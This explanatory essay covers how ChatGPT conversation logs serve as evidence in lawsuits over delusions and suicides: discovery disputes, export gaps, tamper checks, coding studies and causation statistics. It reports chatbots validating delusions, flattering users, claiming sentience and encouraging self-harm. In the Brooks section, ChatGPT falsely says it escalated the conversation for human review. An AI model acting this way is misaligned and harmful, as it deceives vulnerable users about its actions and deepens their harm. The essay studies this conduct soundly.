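The publishers also wanted to analyse the logs. They asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million without identifying information. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) recounts how OpenAI changed its position in October 2025 and proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang rejected the proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her ruling on January 5, 2026.

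OpenAI (2025) had objected that the publishers themselves conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their infringement claims. Fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations would then be relevant. The company also argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025).

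Stein acknowledged the users' privacy interests but found three safeguards protected them: the limited sample, the removal of identifying information, and a protective order restricting who could see the logs. He distinguished the chats from wiretapped calls because users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI. He accepted that unrelated conversations could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work.

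This reasoning could help an estate that wants a whole log. If OpenAI produced only messages that matched a list of search terms, the estate couldn't tell what the search had missed, and a delusion may develop in words that nobody would think to search for. The privacy objection is also weaker when the plaintiff represents the user. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Law that he expected similar requests in the suits over psychological harm.

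The 20 million logs won't help anyone investigate a particular death. They contain no names, and according to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In August, OpenAI denied violating a preservation order and opposed sanctions that could stop it from relying on the 20 million chats, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). Sanctions would penalise OpenAI but wouldn't recover any lost logs.

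### What a full export can lack

Even if the user deleted nothing, an export may lack information that changes how the conversation reads:

- System prompt: The export doesn't normally include it. If ChatGPT plays along with a fiction, the reader can't tell whether OpenAI's instructions encouraged that.
- Memory contents: A reply that seems uncannily perceptive may repeat something the user typed in another chat months before, and its tone may follow custom instructions that the user set. The memory list in the settings shows what ChatGPT has saved now, not what it had saved on the night in question.
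- Exact model version: The export may name GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed the model behind that name several times. It withdrew one update in April 2025, within days, because the model had become too flattering. An investigator who replays a conversation on a different version may get misleading results. Court papers can add to the confusion: Courthouse News quotes Seeborg's ruling as referring to "GPT-o4", although Lyons's suit concerns GPT-4o.
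- Safety flags and reviews: In a suit described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human team reviewed and restored it the next day. The messages alone would not show what the company knew. ChatGPT's data file has included a field for moderation results, but it is usually empty, and an empty field doesn't prove that no filter reacted.
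- Edited messages and regenerated replies: A user can rewrite an earlier message or ask for a new answer, and the app then shows one version at a time. The data file has usually kept the alternatives, but the web page in the export shows only one path through them. Suppose a user regenerated a reply four times before ChatGPT stopped refusing. The page would show one compliant answer and hide four refusals.

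### Testing an export for gaps and tampering

ChatGPT exports have come as ordinary files without a digital signature, so anyone with a text editor can change a sentence. No single test rules this out, but several together make an undetected change much harder:

- Calculate a cryptographic hash of the archive as soon as it arrives. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It can reveal later changes but not earlier ones, so film the download if possible and keep the message that contained the link.
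- Check the links between messages. In conversations.json, each message has an identifier and points to the one before it. A broken link suggests that someone removed a message or damaged the file. A careful forger could repair the link, and a user who deletes a whole chat leaves no break.
- Plot the number of messages per day. Compare any silent period with the phone's usage records or browser history.
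- Compare the log with older copies. If OpenAI produces Soelberg's log, someone could match it against every message visible in his videos. A message missing from the log would show that the log is incomplete, and a difference in wording would call for an explanation.
- Look for references to missing conversations. If ChatGPT mentions a dream that the user describes nowhere in the file, the detail may come from memory or from a deleted chat.
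- Compare the export with a second one and, if possible, with the company's own copy. The family and the company have opposing interests, so a match between their copies is good evidence that neither side changed the text. Both copies come from OpenAI's systems, however, and a chat that OpenAI erased before either side made a copy would be missing from both.

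## Reconstructing a conversation that lasted months

A complete chat log can be too long for anyone to read carefully. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for everyday questions for about two years, according to Michigan Public (2026). In May 2025 he asked it about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Reading it once at 240 words a minute would take about 70 hours.

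Someone who can't read it all will look for the striking parts, and a million words contain enough of those to support several stories. Writers have already drawn at least four from these three weeks:

- Brooks's lawyers, in the amended complaint that Tech Justice Law (2025) published, allege that ChatGPT was a useful tool for nearly two years until, without warning, "the product changed".
- The New York Times treated the case as an example of what can happen to an ordinary person in a very long conversation.
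- Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, concentrated on false claims about the product, poor customer support and unused safety tools.
- If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on a website that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, uses the case to argue that a model can describe right and wrong and still act otherwise.

All four could be right, and each writer can quote real messages. But a reader can't tell from the quotations how typical they are.

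### From the export to a finding

An assessor can reduce this problem by deciding how to read the log before reading it. The assessor starts with the data file from the full export, which keeps edited messages and regenerated replies as separate branches, and has to choose one branch to get a single sequence. Moore and colleagues followed the branch marked as current, or the deepest one if none was marked, and left out hidden system and tool messages. This rule is reasonable, but it drops any refusals on the other branches, so an assessor should record the rule and report how many messages it discarded.

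Dates also need care because ChatGPT's data file has recorded times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is four hours ahead of Toronto in May. A message that Brooks sent at 9 p.m. on May 10 would be dated May 11. After correcting the times, the assessor can divide the log into sessions. ChatGPT's own conversations are a poor unit because a user can leave one and return days later. In Moore and colleagues' logs, the median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. The assessor can instead start a new session after a fixed silence, such as an hour, and check whether a different cutoff changes the result. The cutoff can matter a lot. A total of 300 hours in 21 days is more than 14 hours a day, so it probably depends on how long a pause still counts as part of the conversation.

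The assessor also has to decide whether to begin at the pi question or earlier. The two years before it are the best comparison available, because they contain ChatGPT's answers to the same man on ordinary subjects. If his lawyers are right that the product changed, a coder who doesn't know the dates should find more flattery in the replies from May 2025 than in earlier replies to similar questions.

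The next step is to set a sampling rule. An assessor might draw 20 random messages from each week and read each one with the ten messages around it, then read in full the first day, the last day and any session that mentions an event outside the chat. The two sets should stay separate because only the random messages can support an estimate of how often something happened.

Random samples are likely to miss rare messages. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one message of a kind that occurs once in every 100. But Moore and colleagues confirmed only 69 user messages that expressed suicidal thoughts. If users wrote half of the 391,562 messages, that is about one user message in 2,800, and a random sample of 300 user messages would have only a 10% chance of including one. Somebody therefore has to search the whole log for such messages, by keyword or with a classifier (a program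 that sorts messages into categories), and report the search terms or settings used.

Coding a message means marking whether it fits a written definition, such as "the chatbot claims an ability it lacks". The definition should include examples of messages that don't fit. As with the counts in the Raine case, a second person should code some of the messages independently.

The assessor also has to check the log against outside records. For example, ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws, and his sent emails would show whether and when he did. In Moore and colleagues' study, the journalists who referred some of the participants had already investigated the events in those participants' logs, and their reporting corroborated those events.

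Before publishing, the assessor should show the findings to the user, if they are alive and willing, and to the company. The user can point out a joke or a message that somebody else typed. The company can answer questions about its systems. Neither should be able to change the codes, but the assessor should print their objections beside the findings.

### How the New York Times read the Brooks log

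Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman published their reconstruction in the New York Times on August 8, 2025, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). Brooks gave them his whole ChatGPT history, and they analysed the 21 days that began with the pi question. The transcript filled more than 3,000 pages. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, or about 11 words for each of his.

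The reporters shared parts of the log with outside experts. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the supposed discovery, and the psychiatrist Nina Vasan considered Brooks's state of mind. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, commented on the model's strong tendency to agree with him. According to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, told the reporters that it can be hard for chatbots to recognise that a long conversation has become absurd and to correct course.

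Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his discovery was real, and it reassured him more than 50 times, according to a summary of the case for psychiatrists by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. This is the most useful number in the reconstruction. The Times reports that ChatGPT reassured him every time he asked. That claim is much stronger than a single alarming quotation because it covers all of those exchanges, and anyone with the log could disprove it by finding one exception.

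Hill and Freedman also had Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash pick up the conversation at several points, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. Yet Gemini had helped Brooks escape the delusion when he described his discovery to it in a new chat and it put the chance that he was right near zero. The contrast suggests that the accumulated conversation influenced the replies, whichever model wrote them. But Claude and Gemini had to continue from text that ChatGPT had written, so the test can't show whether either would have reached the same point from a question about pi. A handful of continuations is also too few to estimate how often a model would respond this way, because it can answer the same message differently each time.

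### What Adler found in the same log

*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, contacted Brooks after reading about the case and obtained the full transcript. Adler's main finding came from the end of the transcript, after Brooks had realised the mathematics was false.

As Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation "internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT answered that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT wrote that the conversation was "marked for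 human review as a high-severity incident".

ChatGPT could not start a human review. Adler knew OpenAI's systems, but he found the messages so insistent that he wondered whether the company had added the feature since he left. Nolan reports that Adler asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not.

The log is good evidence that ChatGPT wrote those sentences, but only a check of OpenAI's systems could establish whether a report went anywhere. A careless reader could have concluded from the same messages that OpenAI received an urgent warning that day and ignored it. The company's answer reflected badly on its product but was convenient for its legal defence, since it can't have ignored a report it never received.

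OpenAI Support's replies to Brooks are harder for the company to explain. He had emailed to report severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. After an automated exchange, Support told him how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it stored about him. When he objected that this was a serious report, the next reply discussed chatbot errors in general and suggested the thumbs-down button. The emails are separate from the chat log, and they show that OpenAI received a warning, though after the delusion had ended.

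Adler also applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab and released earlier that year. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, they marked more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Adler ran the classifiers months after the conversation, and his statement that OpenAI's own safety tooling "repeatedly flags" the messages refers to those later results. Like the moderation scores in the Raine complaint, the results are evidence of what a tool could detect, not of what OpenAI saw in May. It would also help to know how often the same classifiers mark ordinary conversations.

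OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Its published statement does not dispute Adler's quotations. However, the Times and Adler both relied on the log supplied by Brooks, who is now suing OpenAI, so their accounts rest on a single source.

### Coding 391,562 messages

The 19 logs in Moore and colleagues' study, published in March 2026, contain 4,761 conversations. At 15 seconds a message, a person would need about 1,600 hours to read all 391,562 messages. The researchers read samples from the logs, drafted 53 codes for labeling the user's or the chatbot's messages, and refined them to 28. The codes cover flattery, affection, delusional content, mental health, and self-harm or violence.

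A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then did the coding. For each code, it read a message along with the three before it and scored how well the message fitted the definition, from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. The researchers raised the cutoff to 9 for self-harm, violence and a few other codes to reduce false alarms.

To test the model, the researchers drew 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random, 560 in total. Three of the researchers labelled each message without seeing the model's label, and the majority label was final.

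The table gives the main rates together with the result of that test. A rate is the average of the participants' own rates.

| What the message contains | Who wrote it | Average rate | Flagged test messages that the human majority confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or encouragement | Chatbot | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Metaphysical themes, such as awakening | Chatbot | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| A claim that the user or their ideas have grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
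| A false claim about the chatbot's abilities | Chatbot | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| A summary of what the user wrote | Chatbot | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsement of a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| A claim or hint that the chatbot is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Delusional thinking | User | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

Some of these rates are much more reliable than others. The humans confirmed nearly every flagged claim of sentience, so the 21.2% is probably close to the true rate. They confirmed only 4 in 13 of the flagged claims of grand significance. If that ratio holds across all the logs and the model missed none, the 37.5% falls to about 12%. The three human labellers also disagreed with one another about the grand-significance code, which suggests that its definition is unclear.

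Averaging by participant gives every log equal weight, though the longest has 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, and the shortest has 125. The model flagged 45,086 chatbot messages as romantic, which is 23% of all chatbot messages if chatbots wrote half of the total. The average across participants is only 9.1%. It describes the typical experience of the 19 people somewhat better, because the 23% figure depends heavily on a few very long logs.

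The researchers checked messages about suicide and violence more carefully. Two of them read every user message the model had flagged and confirmed that 69 of 81 expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 expressed violent ones. This removed false alarms but could not find messages the model had missed, so both totals are minimums.

They report that the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. The paper's figures for violence are inconsistent. It says in two places that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, and in another that it did so in 17%. The paper also gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence, so the 17% may be a copying error.

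Even the one-third figure needs caution. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the model to classify the chatbot's replies. In the test, a majority of the human reviewers confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that the model had flagged as facilitating violence. The model may do better on replies that directly follow a violent message, but the researchers did not test those separately. Also, only two participants sent five or more violent messages.

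Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative position. This doesn't show that romance kept people talking, because longer conversations have more messages left at any given relative position. At the halfway point, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left, while one of 14 has only seven. Any topic that tends to come up in long conversations will therefore tend to have more messages after it, even if it doesn't prolong them. The researchers describe the result as a correlation and acknowledge that causation could run in either direction.

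### What 77.9% agreement means

The model and the human majority agreed on 436 of the 560 test messages, or 77.9%. Some of that agreement would have occurred by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each side answered yes. The model did so for 299 messages (53.4%) and the human majority for 191 (34.1%). If they had answered independently at those rates, both would have answered yes for 18.2% of messages (0.534 × 0.341) and no for 30.7% (0.466 × 0.659), for a total chance agreement of 48.9%.

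Kappa is (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), which comes to 0.566 with unrounded inputs. The model's agreement was therefore a little over halfway between chance and perfect. A reader who has only the published agreement and kappa can calculate chance agreement as (0.779 − 0.566) / (1 − 0.566), or about 49%.

The human labellers agreed with one another only slightly better, scoring 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but their similar values suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the definitions. In one case, the model and one of the humans detected friendly affection in "Roger that, Commander Data", but the researchers later concluded that the message didn't explicitly refer to a relationship.

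Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are no. On the 280 messages drawn at random, the model agreed with the humans 87.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.448. The humans had answered no for 255 of those messages, so a program that answered no every time would have agreed with them 91.1% of the time, more often than the model did, with a kappa of zero.

### How annotation errors change a reported rate

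Moore and colleagues report delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages. To correct that figure, an assessor needs to know how many flagged messages were right and how many unflagged messages should have been flagged:

corrected rate = flagged share × share of flags that are right + unflagged share × share of unflagged messages that the model missed

In the test of this code, the humans confirmed 8 of the 12 flagged messages and found that 2 of the 8 unflagged ones should have been flagged. The corrected rate is therefore 0.155 × 0.667 + 0.845 × 0.25, or about 31%.

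| Error rates used | Flags that are right | Unflagged messages missed | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 15.5% |
| This code's test, with misses assumed to be zero | 67% | 0% | 10.3% |
| This code's test | 67% | 25% | 31.5% |
| All 28 codes together | 61% | 3.1% | 12.1% |

The correction can move the rate in either direction, and the 31.5% is no more reliable than the 15.5%, because it depends on the two messages out of eight that the model missed. If the model had missed only one, the corrected rate would be about 21%. The last row uses far more messages but assumes that the model is as accurate on delusions as on the average code. All three corrections also assume that the model's error rate is the same in every log.

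The model's false positive rate in the test can't be applied to the whole collection, because the researchers raised it by deliberately filling half the test with messages the model had flagged. The paper gives the overall rate as 31.4%, meaning that the model flagged nearly a third of the messages that the humans labelled no. At that rate, the model would flag about 31% of the whole collection even if no messages were delusional, which is twice the share it actually flagged.

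Anyone who repeats the study should check many more unflagged messages. If about 3% of the messages left unflagged for a given code should have been flagged, a random sample of 280 of them would estimate that share to within about two percentage points.

### Who is in the sample

All 19 logs came from volunteers or their relatives, some through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report emotional harm from AI. Because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, the presence of delusions in all 19 is a result of how the logs were selected. The researchers also developed their codes from the same logs they then measured, and chose which behaviours to code partly because they seemed common or worrying.

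Several participants had already appeared in prominent news stories, and the researchers recruited through public notices that included a Bloomberg feature about chatbot delusions. They thank Brooks for helping to connect them with participants, and Jared Moore, the lead researcher, had commented on Brooks's log for the New York Times. The study and the press coverage therefore overlap, so they aren't independent evidence that such cases follow a common pattern.

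Among messages where the researchers could identify the model, 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o and 11.8% from conversations with GPT-5. They found flattery and delusional content with both models but had too little data to compare the two. They also had no clinical diagnoses and no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether praise in 65% of replies is unusual. ChatGPT may praise people almost as often when they ask for help with a cover letter. Moore and colleagues have published their codes and software, so a company or an outside researcher with access to ordinary conversations could check by running the same analysis.

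## Judging whether the chatbot caused the harm

A complete chat log shows what the chatbot wrote and when. Saying that the chatbot caused a death or a psychosis also means claiming that the same person would have come to less harm without it. Epidemiologists call what would have happened without the chatbot the counterfactual. No log contains it, so an assessor has to estimate it from other people's outcomes or infer it from the details of the case.

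The assessor should also say whether the alternative is no chatbot or a safer one. A suicidal teenager might have turned to a web forum if he had no chatbot, but he might have told a parent if the chatbot had stopped role-playing and kept referring him to help. The families suing OpenAI mostly complain about ChatGPT's design, so the relevant comparison in their cases is usually with a safer ChatGPT rather than with no ChatGPT.

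### Why a shocking log isn't enough

Most collections of cases contain only people who came to harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 survey reports of mental health harm. The researchers found clear delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the belief. To tell whether validation is linked to delusions, they would also need to know how often chatbots validate the far-fetched ideas of people who stay well.

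The table shows how much the odds ratio depends on that missing number. The ratio is the odds of validation among the people with delusions (50 to 52) divided by the odds in a comparison group.

| Comparison users whose chatbot validated a far-fetched belief (hypothetical) | Odds ratio | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7 | Validation is much more common among people with delusions |
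| 49% | 1.0 | There is no association |
| 65% | 0.5 | Validation is less common among people with delusions |

The survey is compatible with all three rows. A longer list of cases wouldn't help us choose between them, because it would only increase the 50 and the 52.

Many of the cases in these collections have another possible cause besides the chatbot. In the same survey, 32.4% reported a previous mental illness. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists published cases and what made each person vulnerable. One is a 26-year-old woman whose psychosis centred on "digitally resurrecting" a dead sibling through a chatbot. It began after she had been short of sleep for 36 hours and had started taking stimulants again. Another is a 41-year-old man who had previously had a drug-induced psychosis. He had been using AI for long hours at work, taking hormone supplements and hardly sleeping.

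A chat log that matches a patient's delusion doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the psychosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions of grandeur. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a week of total insomnia, a low fever, cold symptoms and fluctuating confusion, and doctors investigated her extensively for physical illness. People with psychosis have long built delusions from things around them, such as radio and television, so the chatbot could have supplied the content of her delusion even if something else caused her psychosis.

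Heavy use can also be a result of the illness. Mania reduces sleep and makes people talk more, so a jump in messages at 3 a.m. may be an early symptom. A person may confide in a chatbot because they are already suicidal. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed people about psychosis risk and AI use at a single point in time. Such a survey can show that the two are correlated, but not which came first. A bereavement or a lost job could also increase both.

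### What a single log can show

A chat log can be strong evidence that the chatbot caused the harm. Doctors often judge cause in a single case. If a patient on a new drug develops a rash, they ask whether it began after the patient started the drug, went away when they stopped, and came back when they started again. They also ask whether anything else explains it. An assessor can ask similar questions of a chat log, often with more reliable dates than a doctor has.

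*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who used a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. An underlying illness alone is a poor explanation for an act that follows specific advice to do it. Ketamine complicates the case because it can cause psychotic symptoms by itself. But if he took more because the chatbot told him to, then the chatbot also harmed him through the drug.

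In the Raine case, the most important exchange for causation may be the one in which Adam wanted to leave a sign so that somebody would stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. If the full log shows that he meant to leave the sign and gave up the idea after that reply, then ChatGPT removed a chance of rescue. This argument doesn't depend on what made him suicidal, so it holds despite the evidence that he had suicidal thoughts years earlier.

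| Pattern in the log | Why it points to the chatbot | Rival explanation | What could help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot introduces a false belief and the user adopts it | The belief has a source with a date | The user met the idea elsewhere | Browser history, other chats |
| Use rises before the first symptom | The order fits | Relatives missed earlier symptoms | Medical notes, sleep data from a phone |
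| Both sides' messages grow more extreme | The chatbot may be leading | The user leads and the chatbot follows | Coding which side goes further first |
| The chatbot encourages an act and the user does it within hours | Timing and content both fit | The user had already decided and wanted approval | Earlier messages, diaries, texts to friends |
| The user recovers after stopping | Doctors see the same with drug reactions | Treatment worked, or the episode ended by itself | Treatment dates |

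An assessor who already knows the outcome will tend to see warning signs throughout a chat log. One check is to cut off several logs a week before the outcome, mix in logs from heavy users who came to no harm, and ask readers who don't know the cases which ones ended badly. If the readers can't tell, the assessor should be less confident that there was an obvious build-up.

### The deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

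OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The post doesn't give the number of users, but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) applies the percentage to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported, which gives about 1.2 million people.

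The World Health Organization's average suicide rate for 2021 was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to UN News (2025). If those 1.2 million people died by suicide at the average rate, and ChatGPT made no difference to any of them, the expected number of deaths over the next year would be:

1,200,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 = about 107

That is two deaths a week. After each one, the family could find messages about suicide in the account, even though we assumed the chatbot had no effect.

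The 107 is a minimum because people who write about planning suicide are at much higher risk than average. At ten times the average rate, the figure would be about 1,070, and at a hundred times, about 10,700. OpenAI has not published what happened to the users it flagged, so nobody outside the company can say which figure is closest.

The inputs are rough too:

- The 8.9 is age-standardised, meaning that statisticians adjusted it to a standard mix of ages, as IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) specifies. Regional rates run from 4.0 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, which would give between 48 and 138 deaths.
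- Only 86 of the 183 countries in the estimates have death registration good enough to use directly, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. It also warns that officials often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent, so the true rate is probably higher.
- OpenAI warns that it has to tolerate some false positives in order to find rare conversations. If its system wrongly flagged just one user in 1,000, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms.
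- The 0.15% is for one week. Next week's 1.2 million will include many different people, so nobody should multiply the 107 by 52 or treat 1.2 million as the number of users at risk in a year.

The calculation shows that even if ChatGPT were harmless, many people would die after suicidal conversations with it. A list of such deaths, however long, therefore can't prove that chatbots raise the suicide rate.

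The calculation also doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If it raised the risk in this group by half, the 107 deaths would become about 160, and counting cases in the news wouldn't reveal the difference. Across all 800 million users, the average rate implies about 71,000 suicides a year. A 1% change in either direction would be about 700 deaths, far more than the deaths in all the lawsuits combined, but it would probably not be detectable in national statistics.

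### The legal tests

A court must decide even when the science is incomplete. In an American civil case, the plaintiff must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the harm.

Under the usual legal test, called but-for causation, a defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, juries decide whether the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines that as a factor a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. The instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the two tests give the same result in most cases.

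The but-for test and the substantial factor test can give different results when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Neither person who lit a fire would be responsible under the but-for test, because the house would have burned down anyway, but both can be held responsible under the substantial factor test. A similar problem would arise if a man's drug use and chatbot conversations were each enough to cause the same psychosis, though it would be very hard to prove that either was enough.

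A defendant generally can't escape liability because the victim was already ill or unusually fragile. If a chatbot triggered an episode that someone with bipolar disorder would otherwise have avoided, the disorder doesn't cancel the chatbot's contribution, although it may reduce the damages. Suicide cases are harder for plaintiffs because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. The exceptions vary by state, and one applies when the defendant's wrongdoing produced an impulse that the person couldn't control. In the Adam Raine case, the plaintiffs also have to overcome OpenAI's argument that he misused the product.

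### The probability of causation

When good population data exist, an expert can estimate how likely it is that an exposure caused one person's harm. The estimate starts from the relative risk (RR), the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people.

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 unexposed people die, and 15 in every 100,000 exposed people. The RR is 1.5. Ten of the 15 deaths would have happened anyway and five are extra, so the chance that the exposure caused any one of the 15 is 5/15, or 33%. In general:

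probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

| Relative risk | Deaths per 100,000 unexposed | Deaths per 100,000 exposed | Extra deaths | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

"More likely than not" means more than 50%, so some American courts look for a relative risk above 2. The federal appeals court that covers California did so in 1995, in the Daubert case about the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. There is no reliable estimate of relative risk for chatbots and suicide to compare with that threshold.

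Even with one, the formula can mislead because it assumes that the exposure never prevents the harm. Imagine 100,000 users, of whom 20 would die without a chatbot. The chatbot saves five of them and causes five other deaths. Twenty people still die, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although the chatbot caused a quarter of the deaths. This could easily happen with a product that comforts some people and harms others. The formula also doesn't count deaths that would have happened anyway but came sooner because of the exposure.

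The formula describes an average exposed person, but a chat log can show that someone was not average. If the relative risk is 1.5, the odds of causation are 1 to 2. If experts agree that the pattern in this person's log is four times as likely when the chatbot caused the harm as when it didn't, the odds become 4 to 2, and the probability rises from 33% to 67%. The "four times" is hypothetical, and in a real case the two sides' experts would dispute it with very little data. But the arithmetic shows how a plaintiff could win with a relative risk below 2, and why a shocking log shouldn't change the odds if such logs are just as common among unharmed users.

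### Replaying the conversations with other models

Replaying a conversation with a different model can test whether that model would have written something safer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from the same collection of 391,562 messages used in the March study of 19 logs. The researchers split the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and kept 589 conversation histories from 18 users.

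For each user message in a window, the researchers gave a model the real conversation up to that point and recorded its reply. They then discarded the reply and continued from the original transcript, so the model was always responding to a conversation that the original chatbot had helped to produce. GPT-5.1 checked each reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm. The researchers also scored the original chatbot's replies.

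All the tested models showed delusional behaviour less often than the original chatbots had (86.2%). The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4, 50.3% for GPT-4o and 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo's lower rate might help a plaintiff argue that OpenAI already had a less dangerous design, but it also discouraged self-harm less often than GPT-4o did (16.6% against 30.0%).

The most useful result for judging causation is experimental support for the common claim that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.4, each extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how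 often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

The self-harm figure is less certain than it looks because the histories come from only six users, and the 350-message test could include only windows with 350 messages before them. The 41.1% therefore comes from a smaller and possibly more troubled set of conversations than the 30.0%. The researchers repeated the analysis on a constant set of windows for delusional behaviour and discouraging violence, but the paper doesn't report this check for self-harm.

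### Why GPT-4o scored 50.3% instead of 86.2%

GPT-4o wrote 64% of the original replies, yet it scored 36 points lower when the researchers ran it again. One possible reason is that the original replies came from a mixture of models. Another 26% came from models the researchers couldn't identify, and the rest came from GPT-5 and others. Moore and colleagues don't calculate how much this mixture matters, but their figures limit how much of the drop it could explain.

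If every reply from the other models was delusional, those replies would contribute 36.3 of the 86.2 points, leaving 49.9 points for GPT-4o's 63.7% share of replies. GPT-4o's original rate would then be 49.9 / 63.7, or 78.3%, still 28 points above the rerun. So the mix of models can explain at most about 8 points of the 36-point difference, provided that the mix in the delusional histories resembles the mix overall. If some of the unidentified replies came from GPT-4o, the limit is lower.

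Selection probably explains much of the rest, through regression to the mean. The researchers looked for windows in which the behaviour was especially frequent, then checked by hand that it was there. If a model endorses a delusion in half of its replies, more or less at random, and somebody keeps only the windows where it did so at least eight times in ten, the original replies in those windows will score 80% or more. A rerun will score about 50%, even though the model hasn't changed.

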